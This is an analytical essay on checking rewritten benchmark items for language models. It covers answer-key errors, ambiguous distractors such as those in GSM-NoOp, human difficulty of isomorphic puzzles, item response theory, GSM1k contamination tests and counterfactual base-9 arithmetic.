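| Zheng and colleagues | New items written by six models | 3.5–14.1%, by model |

The rates are not directly comparable, because some describe raw output and others describe what remained after filtering. They also depend on how much the rewrite changes. A trained checker accepted 98.6% of a language model's paraphrases of HellaSwag questions, but only 45.6% of its rewrites when the same model had to alter the scene so that a different ending became correct.

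The main fault in the rewritten mathematics problems was incorrect answer keys. With each of the three methods, at least 96% of the rewritten texts were clear and complete. But for two of the methods, the share of correct keys fell from around 90% on the easiest MATH problems to between 75% and 80% on the hardest. A study that used such items could therefore find that models are "more fragile" on hard problems just because more of the keys are wrong.

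Selecting rewrites for difficulty can also favour faulty ones. Sayeedi and colleagues had a language model keep rewriting each problem until a panel of other models failed to solve it. An automatic gate rejected invalid versions, but any faulty version that got through was more likely to defeat the panel. Annotators read 480 of the statements and judged 20 unfaithful, which the researchers removed. If the unread statements have the same error rate, about 70 unfaithful ones remain among the 2,114 in the benchmark. In the test of new items, models that wrote more broken items also tended to write items that separated strong models from weak ones less well. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many sets of items look hard because they are invalid or ambiguous.

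### Four rewrites from the constraint-programming study

Pellegrino and Mauro aimed for semantically equivalent rewrites. One way to judge whether they succeeded is to ask if a careful person who had never seen the original would write the same constraint model. The researchers did not give the rewrites to people, so readers can judge this only from the wording. Any solution that obeys the rules solves a *satisfaction* problem, while an *optimisation* problem requires the best one.

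In the first rewrite of Sudoku, the digits become queens in nine different garments on a 9×9 board, and a queen can attack only queens in the same garment. All three language models handled this version. The second rewrite adds an instruction to "maximise the number of queens garments on the board" while avoiding attacks, and all three language models wrote optimisation models, which counted as incorrect. Pellegrino and Mauro conjecture that the word "maximise" made the language models overlook the satisfaction problem that the rest of the description implied.

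A careful person would probably write an optimisation model too, because the text asks for a maximum. If the model maximises the number of queens, the problem stays the same, because the best boards are the full ones, which are the valid Sudoku grids. If it maximises the number of different garments, nine queens are enough and the rest of the board can stay empty. On a 4×4 board with four garments, there are 288 valid full grids, but 43,680 ways to place just four queens in four different garments (16 × 15 × 14 × 13). One reading of the added instruction therefore keeps the problem and another changes it, and answers based on either reading lost marks.

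**Car Sequencing.** The task is to order cars on an assembly line so that no station gets too many cars close together that need the option it installs. Renker's *Modeling the Car Sequencing Problem* lists a separate demand for each type of car among the requirements, and the formal version in CSPLib's *Car Sequencing* likewise includes a required quantity for each class. When the problem was reworded with knapsacks in place of cars, all three language models used a single total demand instead, a mistake none had made with the cars. Because the two descriptions are very similar on this point, Pellegrino and Mauro think the models had already learned the car problem.

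The original description, by Smith, begins "A number of cars are to be produced", and the rewrite asks for "a certain number of different knapsacks". Neither phrase gives a number for each type, which makes the item a poor test of reasoning. Someone who had never seen the car problem could reasonably choose a single total. If the language models supplied the missing rule from memory when they read about cars, their success on the original is good evidence of recall. Their failure on the knapsacks is much weaker evidence about their reasoning, because they would have had to guess a rule the sentence omits.

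The rewrite may also have lost the central decision in the problem by not making clear that order matters. None of the language models produced a valid production schedule for the knapsacks, and Pellegrino and Mauro note that the modified descriptions never use the word "schedule". Smith's version explicitly requires the cars to form a sequence. The distractor version also gives the company a goal of maximising what each knapsack can hold, so a careful person would again have reason to write an optimisation model.

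In Lee's original Secret Shopper problem, a cosmetics company sends disguised shoppers to assess its sales staff. Four different shoppers visit each of the 35 salespeople, and the shoppers are in four groups of ten. The rewrite moved the problem to law enforcement and removed some redundant figures. All three language models then left out the rule that different officers must visit each worker. Pellegrino and Mauro suggest that the removed calculations had made the original easier to model.

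In Lee's text, five shoppers in each group make three visits and five make four, for a total of 35 visits, one for every sales person. These figures confirm that each sales person should see one shopper from each group. Without them, a reader has to infer this rule from the phrase "shoppers of different varieties", which could also mean at least two varieties. If the rewrite still states the rule clearly enough that a careful person would include it, the two versions are equivalent, though the new one is harder. If only the figures made the rule clear, the rewrite can be read in two ways.

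The distractor in this problem is less defensible. It begins "Each agent has a personal workload limit to avoid burnout", but doesn't state the limit. Claude 4 and GPT-4 added a workload constraint. A careful person would probably ask for the limit, or include a placeholder for it in the constraint model.

The original Social Golfers problem, by Harvey, has 32 golfers who play each week in groups of four. The task is to schedule as many weeks as possible without any two golfers playing together twice. In the rewrite, the golfers become scientists working in teams. The distractor puts eight scientists in each of four research areas and adds that the coordinator wants the teams "as interdisciplinary as possible, ideally having one scientist from each area". All three language models added a constraint for interdisciplinary teams. Pellegrino and Mauro count this constraint as a mistake because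 the problem's objective never mentions such teams.

But the original also words its objective as a wish, since the golfers "would like" a schedule that lasts as many weeks as possible. A reader who ignored wishes would have nothing to maximise. The coordinator's preference also changes the solutions. A golfer meets three new people a week and has 31 others to meet, so a schedule can last at most 10 weeks, and 10-week schedules exist. If every team has one scientist from each area, a scientist can meet only the 24 people from other areas, so a schedule can last at most eight weeks. The word "ideally" suggests that this preference can give way, so a careful person might add it as a secondary goal or ask which goal matters more, but hardly anyone would write exactly the same constraint model as for the golfers.

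The problem extends well beyond these four items. Nine of the 11 distractors contain a goal, a wish, a limit or a demand, and a tenth includes a warning that some arrangements "may not be feasible". In the music version of a problem about binary sequences, the composer "must" take a certain effect into account. The language models were best at ignoring such additions when the description contained an explicit formula. Pellegrino and Mauro conclude that mathematics anchors the models' reasoning. It could equally be that a formula makes the task clear despite the added sentence.

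### The dispute over GSM-NoOp

A much more influential result has been disputed over the same question, whether an added sentence is really irrelevant. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers. For a test called GSM-NoOp, it added a statement to each template that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

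GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the templates without such statements to 63.1% with them, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The small model Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, scoring 65 points lower than on the original GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them, and that their reasoning is closer to pattern matching than to formal logic.

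The researchers had not released the GSM-NoOp items, so a re-test in March 2026 had to create new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. On these, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classed each distractor as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and rated only 117 (12.4%) as irrelevant. On those 117 items, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not distinguishable from no drop. The GPT-4o version dated from August 2024, so progress in newer models cannot explain its result. The researcher who ran the re-test concluded that it was reasonable for the models to use the added facts, because someone who mentions a fact in a question probably wants it used.

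The auditor was clearly right to reject some of the distractors. One stated that three of a player's baskets had been reclassified from three points to two, which changes his total. Other rejections are less obviously right. The auditor rejected a remark that the same bags held 8 kg each last season but accepted one about unpaid days off in an earlier month, although most people would ignore both.

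These borderline cases point to the main weakness of the re-test, which is that language models did the auditing. If models do have trouble recognising irrelevant facts, an auditing model would label many harmless distractors as ambiguous. The researchers would discard those items, only the distractors that models find easy would remain, and the drop would vanish even if every original item had been valid. The result could therefore reflect either ambiguous items or a weakness that solvers and auditors share. GPT-5.5 also rejected 88% of the items, although the distractor had caused GPT-4o to err on only about a third of them, so many of the rejected items had evidently caused no trouble.

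A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the items. Its agreement with GPT-5.5 was poor, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The drop disappeared under both auditors, which makes their disagreement less damaging. If the kappa refers to the choice between keeping and discarding, they agreed on about 73% of the items and Opus kept nearly everything that GPT-5.5 kept, so they differed mainly in strictness. The small number of items is also a limitation. With 117, each answer is worth almost a percentage point, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of a few points, though not one of 30.

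Other evidence suggests that misjudging what the questioner wants does not fully explain models' errors on GSM-NoOp. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two small models eight worked examples from other GSM-NoOp problems, each of which correctly ignored the added statement. These examples should have helped with such a misjudgment, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A later study, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), rebuilt GSM-NoOp with a human choosing one of three candidate distractors for each template. Accuracy still fell by about 10 points. Filler sentences of the same length, with the same number of digits, lowered it by five to seven points, and filler without digits had no detectable effect. Much of the drop may therefore come from an extra number in the text, whatever the sentence around it means.

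The results suggest that ambiguous statements inflated the original drops, probably by a lot for the stronger models, but they don't show that models are never distracted. None of the three studies reports how people answered the items. If 200 people had solved the kiwi problem and its companions, their answers would have shown which statements a reasonable reader uses, with no need for a language model's classifications.

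### A checking procedure

The first step is to give each rewrite to at least two people who have not seen the original. They solve it and write down what they think the problem is, which in constraint programming means listing the unknowns, the rules and the objective. Someone who knows the car problem may fill in the demand for each type without noticing that the knapsack text leaves it out. Shi and colleagues applied this idea to their automatic validator, a language model that had to answer each altered task without being told how it was made. The human experts who checked the tasks afterwards could see the original and the full history of changes, which helps in spotting a broken rule but makes it easier to read the intended meaning into an unclear text.

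Next, the researchers recompute the answer key from the rewritten text instead of copying or adjusting the old one. Sayeedi and colleagues ran a reference program on every example in a rewritten problem and rejected the rewrite if the outputs differed. Zhou and colleagues kept only problems whose answers had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. This removed all the wrong keys they could detect, but they lost 12% of the GSM8K problems and 41% of the MATH problems. The proof covers only the formal statement, and a language model judged whether that statement matched the English text, so people still need to read the text.

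For problems that a solver can handle, the third step is to compare the solution sets *S* and *S′* on small instances. One person models the original, someone who has not seen it models the rewrite, and the solver lists every solution to each. For example, an order might be for two knapsacks of type A and one of type B, with no capacity limits. There are three possible sequences (AAB, ABA and BAA) if the original sets a demand for each type, but eight if the rewrite gives only the total demand of three. The different counts show that the rewrite has lost a constraint. An order with only one type would have one sequence under either version, so the instances should include cases in which each constraint rules something out. For optimisation problems, the comparison should cover the best achievable value and all the solutions that reach it.

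The fourth step is to search for second readings. A checker can try to defend an answer other than the one in the key, and models' wrong answers can supply candidates. If several models answer 185 to the kiwi problem, someone should ask whether 185 is defensible. Language models can help with the search. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model received each question with its official key and several sample answers, and flagged questions that seemed invalid so that human experts could review them. Of the flagged questions, 98% were invalid, but this figure doesn't show how many faults the model missed. Human reviewers judged about 30 of 100 questions invalid, and in nearly all of them the fault lay in the grading, not in the question or the key. These were original benchmark items, so the originals need the same scrutiny as the rewrites.

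Patterns across models can also reveal faulty rewrites. *CleanScore* tests for rewrites that several models fail together, and for items where models fail the original but pass both rewrites, which would suggest that a rewrite gives away a hint. On GSM8K, models failed together on four items, compared with 3.4 expected by chance, and the second test found no sign of hints.

After these checks, two annotators independently label every rewrite as valid or invalid and report how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when invalid items are rare. Suppose each annotator rejects five of 100 rewrites, but only two of the rejected items are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100 items, yet on only two of the eight that either of them doubted. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

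*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If two annotators each reject 5% of items and agree on 94%, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37. Zhang and colleagues also found high agreement with low kappa in part of their set of 240 rewrites. Overall, their annotators agreed on 95% and kappa was 0.72, but for rewrites that stripped out surface detail, agreement was 91.2% and kappa was only 0.34. It is best to report both agreement and kappa, along with how many items each annotator rejected and how many both rejected.

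Finally, the researchers report the drop with and without the doubtful items, removing each doubtful rewrite together with its original. They should decide which items are doubtful before testing any models, or they may be tempted to discard the items the models got wrong.

In the constraint-programming study, two doubtful rewrites, Car Sequencing and Secret Shopper, make a large difference to the result. With a new context and no distractor, the number of correct answers fell from 30 out of 33 to 22, a drop of 24 percentage points. The two problems account for five correct answers on the originals and none on the rewrites. Without them, the score falls from 25 out of 27 to 22 out of 27, a drop of 11 points. This calculation is biased towards a small drop because it removes two items that every language model failed in rewritten form, and it was made after the results were known. A similar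 calculation isn't worth making for the versions with distractors, because removing every problem whose distractor states a goal, wish, limit or demand would leave only two.

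## Checking that a rewritten item is equally hard

A rewrite can be semantically equivalent to its original and still be much harder to solve.

### One puzzle, several stories

Psychologists have studied this effect with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks of different sizes between pegs, one at a time. Beginning in the 1970s, John Hayes, Herbert Simon and later Kenneth Kotovsky gave people the three-disk puzzle and versions of it with new stories. The versions were isomorphic, meaning every position and legal move in one had a counterpart in the others. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules for two versions about monsters that hold globes.

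| | One move | What may move | Where it may not go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Put a disk on another peg | Only the top disk on a peg | Onto a smaller disk |
| Monster Move | Pass a globe to another monster | Only the larger globe, if a monster holds two | To a monster holding a larger globe |
| Monster Change | Change the size of a globe | Only the larger monster's globe, if two are the same size | To the size of a larger monster's globe |

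In Monster Move, the monsters stand in for the pegs and the globes for the disks, with large and small reversed. In Monster Change, the monsters stand in for the disks and the three globe sizes for the pegs. People took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tested a wider range of versions, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the ordinary puzzle with disks. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, cite average times of under two minutes for the disk version and half an hour for Monster Change.

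Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the gap to limited working memory. To check a move in Monster Move, a person compares the sizes of two globes. In Monster Change, they must first imagine one globe at its new size. This extra work per move is small, but it kept people from planning even two moves ahead, so their moves brought them no closer to the goal. Once practice had made the rules easier to apply, they finished every version in roughly the last minute.

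Lewis and Spoor put more weight on physical intuition. People already know that a disk keeps its size and that a disk at the bottom of a stack can't be moved, so they don't have to memorise these rules. Globes that change size violate such expectations, so intuition doesn't help the solver. People who could click on globes on a screen and watch the result solved Monster Change in about half the time that others needed with pencil and paper, but the same kind of display made people slower at the Tower of Hanoi.

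Something similar may have happened when Pellegrino and Mauro replaced the cars with knapsacks, since an assembly line implies an order that a set of knapsacks does not.

Other changes of story leave a problem equally hard. In one classic puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river safely. Replacing them with elves and men had no measurable effect on how long people took or which moves they made.

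A familiar setting can also make a problem easier, as in Peter Wason's 1966 selection task. Four cards show 3, 8, blue and red, and each has a number on one side and a colour on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that any card with an even number is blue on the other side? The answer is the 8 and the red card, and most people get it wrong. But people usually succeed when the rule is something like "anyone drinking beer must be over 18" and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. They turn over the beer and the 16.

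The two tasks have the same logical form, but they may not be quite the same problem. In the first, people test whether a rule is true, while in the second they take the rule for granted and look for who might be breaking it. Either way, someone who concluded from the two scores that people had memorised the drinking rule would have missed simpler explanations.

### Radicals and incidentals

Exam designers who generate many versions of one question call the features that drive its difficulty **radicals**, and the features they hope they can vary without changing its difficulty **incidentals**. In the problem about Maya's pencils, the number of steps is a radical and Maya's name is an incidental. Most modified-benchmark studies change what the researchers take to be incidentals and hold the radicals fixed.

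The monster puzzles show why this needs testing. Changing disks to globes affected the difficulty and changing missionaries to elves did not, though both changes look incidental. Whether a feature is incidental also depends on the solver. The size of the numbers, for example, matters a great deal in mental arithmetic but hardly at all with a calculator. If the working-memory explanation is right, the monster puzzles are hard because of a human limitation that a language model, which can write down every position, may not share.

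Statistical models for families of generated questions commonly let each version's difficulty vary around a family average, so a rewrite may be harder or easier than its original. These differences largely cancel out over many items if some rewrites are a little harder and others a little easier, but adding items doesn't help if nearly all the rewrites are harder. That can easily happen when a template draws its numbers from a wider range than the original author used, which is a concern with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic.

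### Removing the right option

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) left multiple-choice questions unchanged but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. A model can no longer succeed by associating the question with a familiar answer, because that answer is gone. They argue that it has to reject each of the other options instead.

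The study applied the change to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and to 950 questions from Spanish university-entrance exams that had never been public. Professional translators had translated the MMLU questions into Spanish and the exam questions into English. The models answered without worked examples. The paper reports losses as percentages of each model's original accuracy, and these averaged 57% on MMLU in English. Average accuracy there fell from 66% to 30%, a drop of 36 percentage points. All the models are now old, but the pattern across them is informative.

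| English MMLU | Original (%) | Modified (%) | Drop (points) | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 24 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 26 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 46 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 12 | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 29 | 11 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 57 | 86% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops probably answer mostly from memory. The table gives reasons to doubt that. Llama-2-7B had the smallest drop in points, but it started at 40% on questions with four options, so it could lose only 15 points before reaching the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the modified questions. A model that could no longer use remembered answers and knew nothing else would still have scored about 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the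 others". The researchers themselves suggest that models have learned that this option is seldom correct, which is a learned habit but not recall of the benchmark.

The modification can also make a question harder for someone who reasons well. Suppose a student recognises a correct option 90% of the time and can rule out any given wrong option 90% of the time. On the original question, the student only has to recognise the correct option. On the modified one, the student has to rule out all three wrong options, and if the judgements are independent, the chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The student's accuracy drops by 17 percentage points with no memorisation involved. The problem is worse for questions that ask for the *best* answer, because removing the best option makes the second best the best of those that remain.

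Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not test people on the modified questions, and they recommend a human comparison as future work. Another useful control would be to replace a *wrong* option in the original questions with "None of the other answers". Both versions would then contain the phrase, and a model that tends to avoid it would score higher when that option is wrong and lower when it is right.

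The researchers also looked for signs of contamination that the added difficulty alone would not explain. Average drops were larger on the public questions (57%) than on the private ones (50%), as contamination would predict. But the two sets come from different exams, and the wrong options may be easier to rule out in one of them. The comparison with translated questions is evidence against contamination. The averages in the paper show slightly smaller drops when questions are in their original language, which models are more likely to have seen: 56.9% in English against 58.4% in Spanish for MMLU, which was written in English, and 49.8% in Spanish against 50.2% in English for the Spanish exams. The abstract, however, reports larger drops in the original language.

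### Measuring difficulty

The most direct measure of an item's difficulty for people is the share who solve it, or how long they take. Both depend heavily on who takes part. Average times for Monster Change range from 14 minutes in one group that Lewis and Spoor cite to 42 minutes among their own six pencil-and-paper participants. A difference that large between groups would hide almost any difference between an original and its rewrite. Researchers should therefore draw all solvers from the same group and randomly assign each person only one version of any item.

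For models, the simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of a set of reference models that get it wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) define difficulty this way in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* and stress that it depends on which models are in the set. For example, 70% of small models might fail an item that every large model gets right.

**Item response theory**, a method from educational testing, separates the difficulty of an item from the ability of those who answer it. In its simplest version, each solver has an ability *θ* and each item has a difficulty *d*, and both are numbers on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

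*P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − θ))*

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. If a solver's ability is 1 and an item's difficulty is 0, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Suppose that a rewrite adds 0.5 to the difficulty. The solver's chance falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.61), or 62%. The same rewrite has quite different effects on stronger and weaker solvers:

| Ability minus original difficulty | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy on the rewrite | Drop |
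|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| −3 | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

A middling model can therefore lose four times as many points as a strong one just because the rewrites are harder, even if both rely equally on memory. For the same reason, researchers should not subtract one model's drop from another's if the two start at very different accuracies. Suppose a rewrite lowers the accuracy of comparison models from 60% to 55%. In the formula, that is an increase in difficulty of about 0.2, which would lower a model at 90% to 88%. Added difficulty would explain two points of that model's drop, not five. This result is approximate because the calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult and that a rewrite adds the same difficulty for both models.

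Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used this formula to estimate the difficulty of items in 25 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they chose 12 models across the whole range of ability, with sizes from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and let each model attempt an item up to 32 times. The spread matters because an item that every model solves, or that none does, reveals little about its difficulty.

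They prefer the method to plain failure rates because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, as well as how many fail. The one-parameter formula does this only to a limited extent. If the same models answer all the items, two items with the same number of correct answers get the same estimated difficulty, whichever models solved them. *RIDE* gives an apparent counterexample in which two mathematics questions were each answered correctly by 13 of 35 models but had estimated difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78. The paper attributes the difference to stronger models having solved the first, but it probably comes from the 400 simulated test-takers that the researchers added to the 35 real ones. The formula is most useful when different models have answered different items, or for converting a change in difficulty into an expected drop, as above.

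### Whether items that are hard for people are hard for models

The evidence suggests that researchers who match items on human data cannot safely assume that the items are also matched for models. *RIDE* compares the estimated difficulty of 2,000 advanced mathematics questions for its 35 models with human-centred ratings of the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 means that the two orderings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated. The plain failure rate also had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings. Difficulty estimates based on 11 models from a single family, Qwen, agreed less with the ratings (0.28).

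The human difficulty ratings in this comparison follow a scale from the Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and do not record how many people solved each question. Researchers also use language models to apply the scale, so some ratings do not come from people. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a set of olympiad problems, uses the website's ratings where they exist and GPT-4o's estimates for the rest. Nearly all the questions in the comparison were also difficult, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to lower a correlation.

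Bao and colleagues found somewhat better agreement between human and model difficulty, using eight models and 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics with human-derived difficulty labels. The correlations for the two sets were 0.35 and 0.54. This suggests that human difficulty is informative about model difficulty but cannot replace measuring it.

Neither study measured whether a rewrite that makes a problem harder for people also makes it harder for models, which is the more relevant question for rewrites. The correlations compare different problems, such as a geometry question with one on probability, whereas an original and its rewrite share the same mathematics. The correlation between the effects of rewriting on people and on models could be higher or lower than 0.34. Until someone measures it, human data are most useful as a warning. If people solve the rewrite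 noticeably less often than the original, the researchers have made it harder in some way and should find out how before testing any models. The rewrite may still be harder for models even if people do equally well on both.

Matching items on model data can hide contamination. If the comparison models have memorised the originals, the originals will look easier than they are, and the rewrites will look harder by comparison. Researchers who then discard the "harder" rewrites also discard evidence of memorisation. The comparison models therefore need to be free of the contamination under study.

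*RIDE* presents models' lower accuracy on rewritten competition problems as evidence of limited robustness. The researchers trained a language model to rewrite the problems, rewarded it for making them harder for models, and instructed it to write a "significantly more difficult version". The rewrites could include more calculation, hidden conditions and more advanced concepts. Across the tested models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.7% of its original value, though GPT-5 solved only two fewer of the 30 problems in one set and just as many of the 40 in the other. The losses could reflect the added difficulty rather than limited robustness, since a good student would also lose marks on problems deliberately made harder.

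The researchers anticipated this objection and looked separately at rewrites with only "surface" changes, which they assumed were no harder for people. Significantly more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹), and they concluded that the cause was a lack of robustness, not added difficulty. But the test they used can show only that accuracy fell, not why, and no people solved the problems to check the assumption. Their surface changes also include new numbers and distracting information, both of which can make a problem harder.

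Their second argument is that added difficulty should have produced drops of different sizes on easy, medium and hard problems, whereas the drops they found were fairly similar. The formula from item response theory predicts otherwise:

| Original difficulty | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on surface rewrites | Drop | Implied increase in *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.0% | 68.6% | 11.4 points | 0.61 |
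| Medium | 68.6% | 55.7% | 12.9 points | 0.55 |
| Hard | 62.5% | 43.8% | 18.8 points | 0.76 |

The last column is the increase in difficulty that would produce each drop if all the models and problems in a row were alike. An increase of around 0.6 on every problem would produce close to the observed drops for the easy and medium problems, and most of the drop for the hard ones. We would therefore expect this result if all the rewrites were simply harder, and it can't distinguish that explanation from a lack of robustness.

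### How GSM1k matched new problems to old ones

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to match difficulty more carefully in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new school word problems, called GSM1k, to resemble those in GSM8K. The writers did not use language models, so the problems could not have been copied from a model's training data, and the researchers kept the set private. The new problems were not paired one-to-one with the old ones, so the researchers had to match the two sets as wholes.

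The researchers first matched the number of steps. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a certain number of operations and wrote new ones that needed the same number. The share of problems at each number of operations matched the original benchmark. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This and a final quality check reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The answers still tended to be slightly larger than in GSM8K, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to match the distributions of answer size.

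The researchers next tested the match in three ways. First, they showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one new, and asked them to find the odd one out. People picked the new problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. This is good evidence that the new problems looked like the old ones, though the monster puzzles show that problems that look alike can differ in difficulty.

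In the second test, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, with standard deviations of about one problem. GSM1k therefore seems to be no harder, and perhaps slightly easier, but the comparison is imprecise with so few people. If the standard deviations describe the spread between people and the two averages are treated as independent, the data are compatible with people solving anywhere from about 12% fewer problems on GSM1k to about 26% more.

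The third test used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K because their training text predates it. They did about equally well on both sets of problems. The idea is excellent, but such old models are poor at arithmetic. If the new problems were harder by 0.5 logits, a model that solves 3% of the original problems would still solve about 1.8% of the new ones, a difference too small to notice. A comparison model is much more informative if its accuracy is closer to 50%.

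No single test is conclusive, but together they make it unlikely that GSM1k is much harder than GSM8K. GSM1k is more likely to be slightly easier. Discarding every problem on which two people disagreed would remove confusing and difficult ones, and some models, especially those in the Claude family, scored slightly higher on the new problems. An easier new set would hide some of the effect of memorisation, but it could not cause a drop in scores.

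The drops that Zhang, Da and colleagues did find are therefore fairly convincing. Scores fell by up to 8 points on GSM1k, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But the models had not merely memorised answers, since even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems.

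The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. This could mean that their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data, or that the models were good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without recalling them. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the benchmark out of the training data of only its largest model.

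This result also bears on the drop of around 10 points that Xu and colleagues found when only the numbers in GSM8K problems changed. The GSM1k study tested a somewhat different set of models, so the results can't be compared directly. But if strong models do equally well on entirely new problems with answers of a similar size, a 10-point drop on lightly edited ones is hard to explain by lost recall alone. Invalid items or harder numbers probably account for part of it.

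A study that rewrites existing items can copy most of this procedure and improve on it. The researchers first list the features that could affect difficulty, such as the number of steps, the size of the numbers, the length of the text and any rules the original setting supplied, and compare the two versions on each. They then need enough human solvers to detect a difference that matters. If 20 people answer each version of 50 items, the study collects 1,000 answers per version. If people solve about 80% of the items, the difference between the two solve rates has a standard error of about 1.8 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. That is precise enough to detect rewrites that are 5 points harder.

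For constraint programming, the check needs students or practitioners who can write a constraint model, as the language models had to, rather than just solve the puzzles. They are harder to recruit than people who can only solve the puzzles. Pellegrino and Mauro had only 11 problems, so even 10 people per version would have given just 110 answers for each, too few to measure a small difference in difficulty. That would probably have been enough to show whether people, too, leave out the demand for each type of knapsack.

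## Ruling out failures caused by side demands

A model can fail a rewritten item for a reason unrelated to the capability being tested, even if people find the item about as hard as the original. Developmental psychologists often face this problem, because a young child may fail a reasoning test after misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these side demands "task demands" and distinguish them from difficulty. For example, using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums into a story adds a side demand.

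Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same capability. In one of their questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. They either had the model write the coat's price or compared the probabilities it gave to the right answer ($1.50) and a tempting wrong answer ($3). Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A rewrite that adds a side demand will therefore tend to lower weaker models' scores more, and researchers could mistake the larger drop for heavier reliance on memory.

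A **control task** contains the suspected side demand and as little else as possible. For the pencil problem with 8,417 pencils in each box, the control is the bare calculation 3 × 8,417 − 6. If the model gets this wrong too, its failure on the story problem is weak evidence about its reasoning. If it gets the calculation right, weak arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for the failure, though other explanations remain.

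### Changed rules and the comprehension check

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an influential study of 11 tasks, used controls of this kind. It describes a task as a function *f_w* that maps an input *x* to an output *y* under a set of background conditions *w*, called a world. For addition, *x* is a pair of numbers, *y* is their sum, and *w* includes the number base. Most modified-benchmark studies change *x*, but Wu and colleagues changed *w*, from the default world that most text assumes to a less common, "counterfactual" one. They expected that a model with a general ability to add would do about as well in both worlds if the sums were equally hard.

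One of their changed worlds uses base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 25 and 37, we first add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63, where base 10 would give 62.

A model might fail a base-9 task because it overlooked or misunderstood the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a second task *g_w* that is simpler than *f_w* but also has different answers in the two worlds. For base 9, they asked for the number that follows a given one. The number after 38 is 40, but a model working in base 10 would answer 39. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in 8, which need a carry, and half used numbers ending in 0, which don't. A model that ignored the base would get only the questions ending in 0 right and score 50%.

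| Accuracy (%) | Addition in base 10 | Addition in base 9 | Next number in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 | 77.0 |
| Claude | 98.7 | 0.9 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 53.5 |

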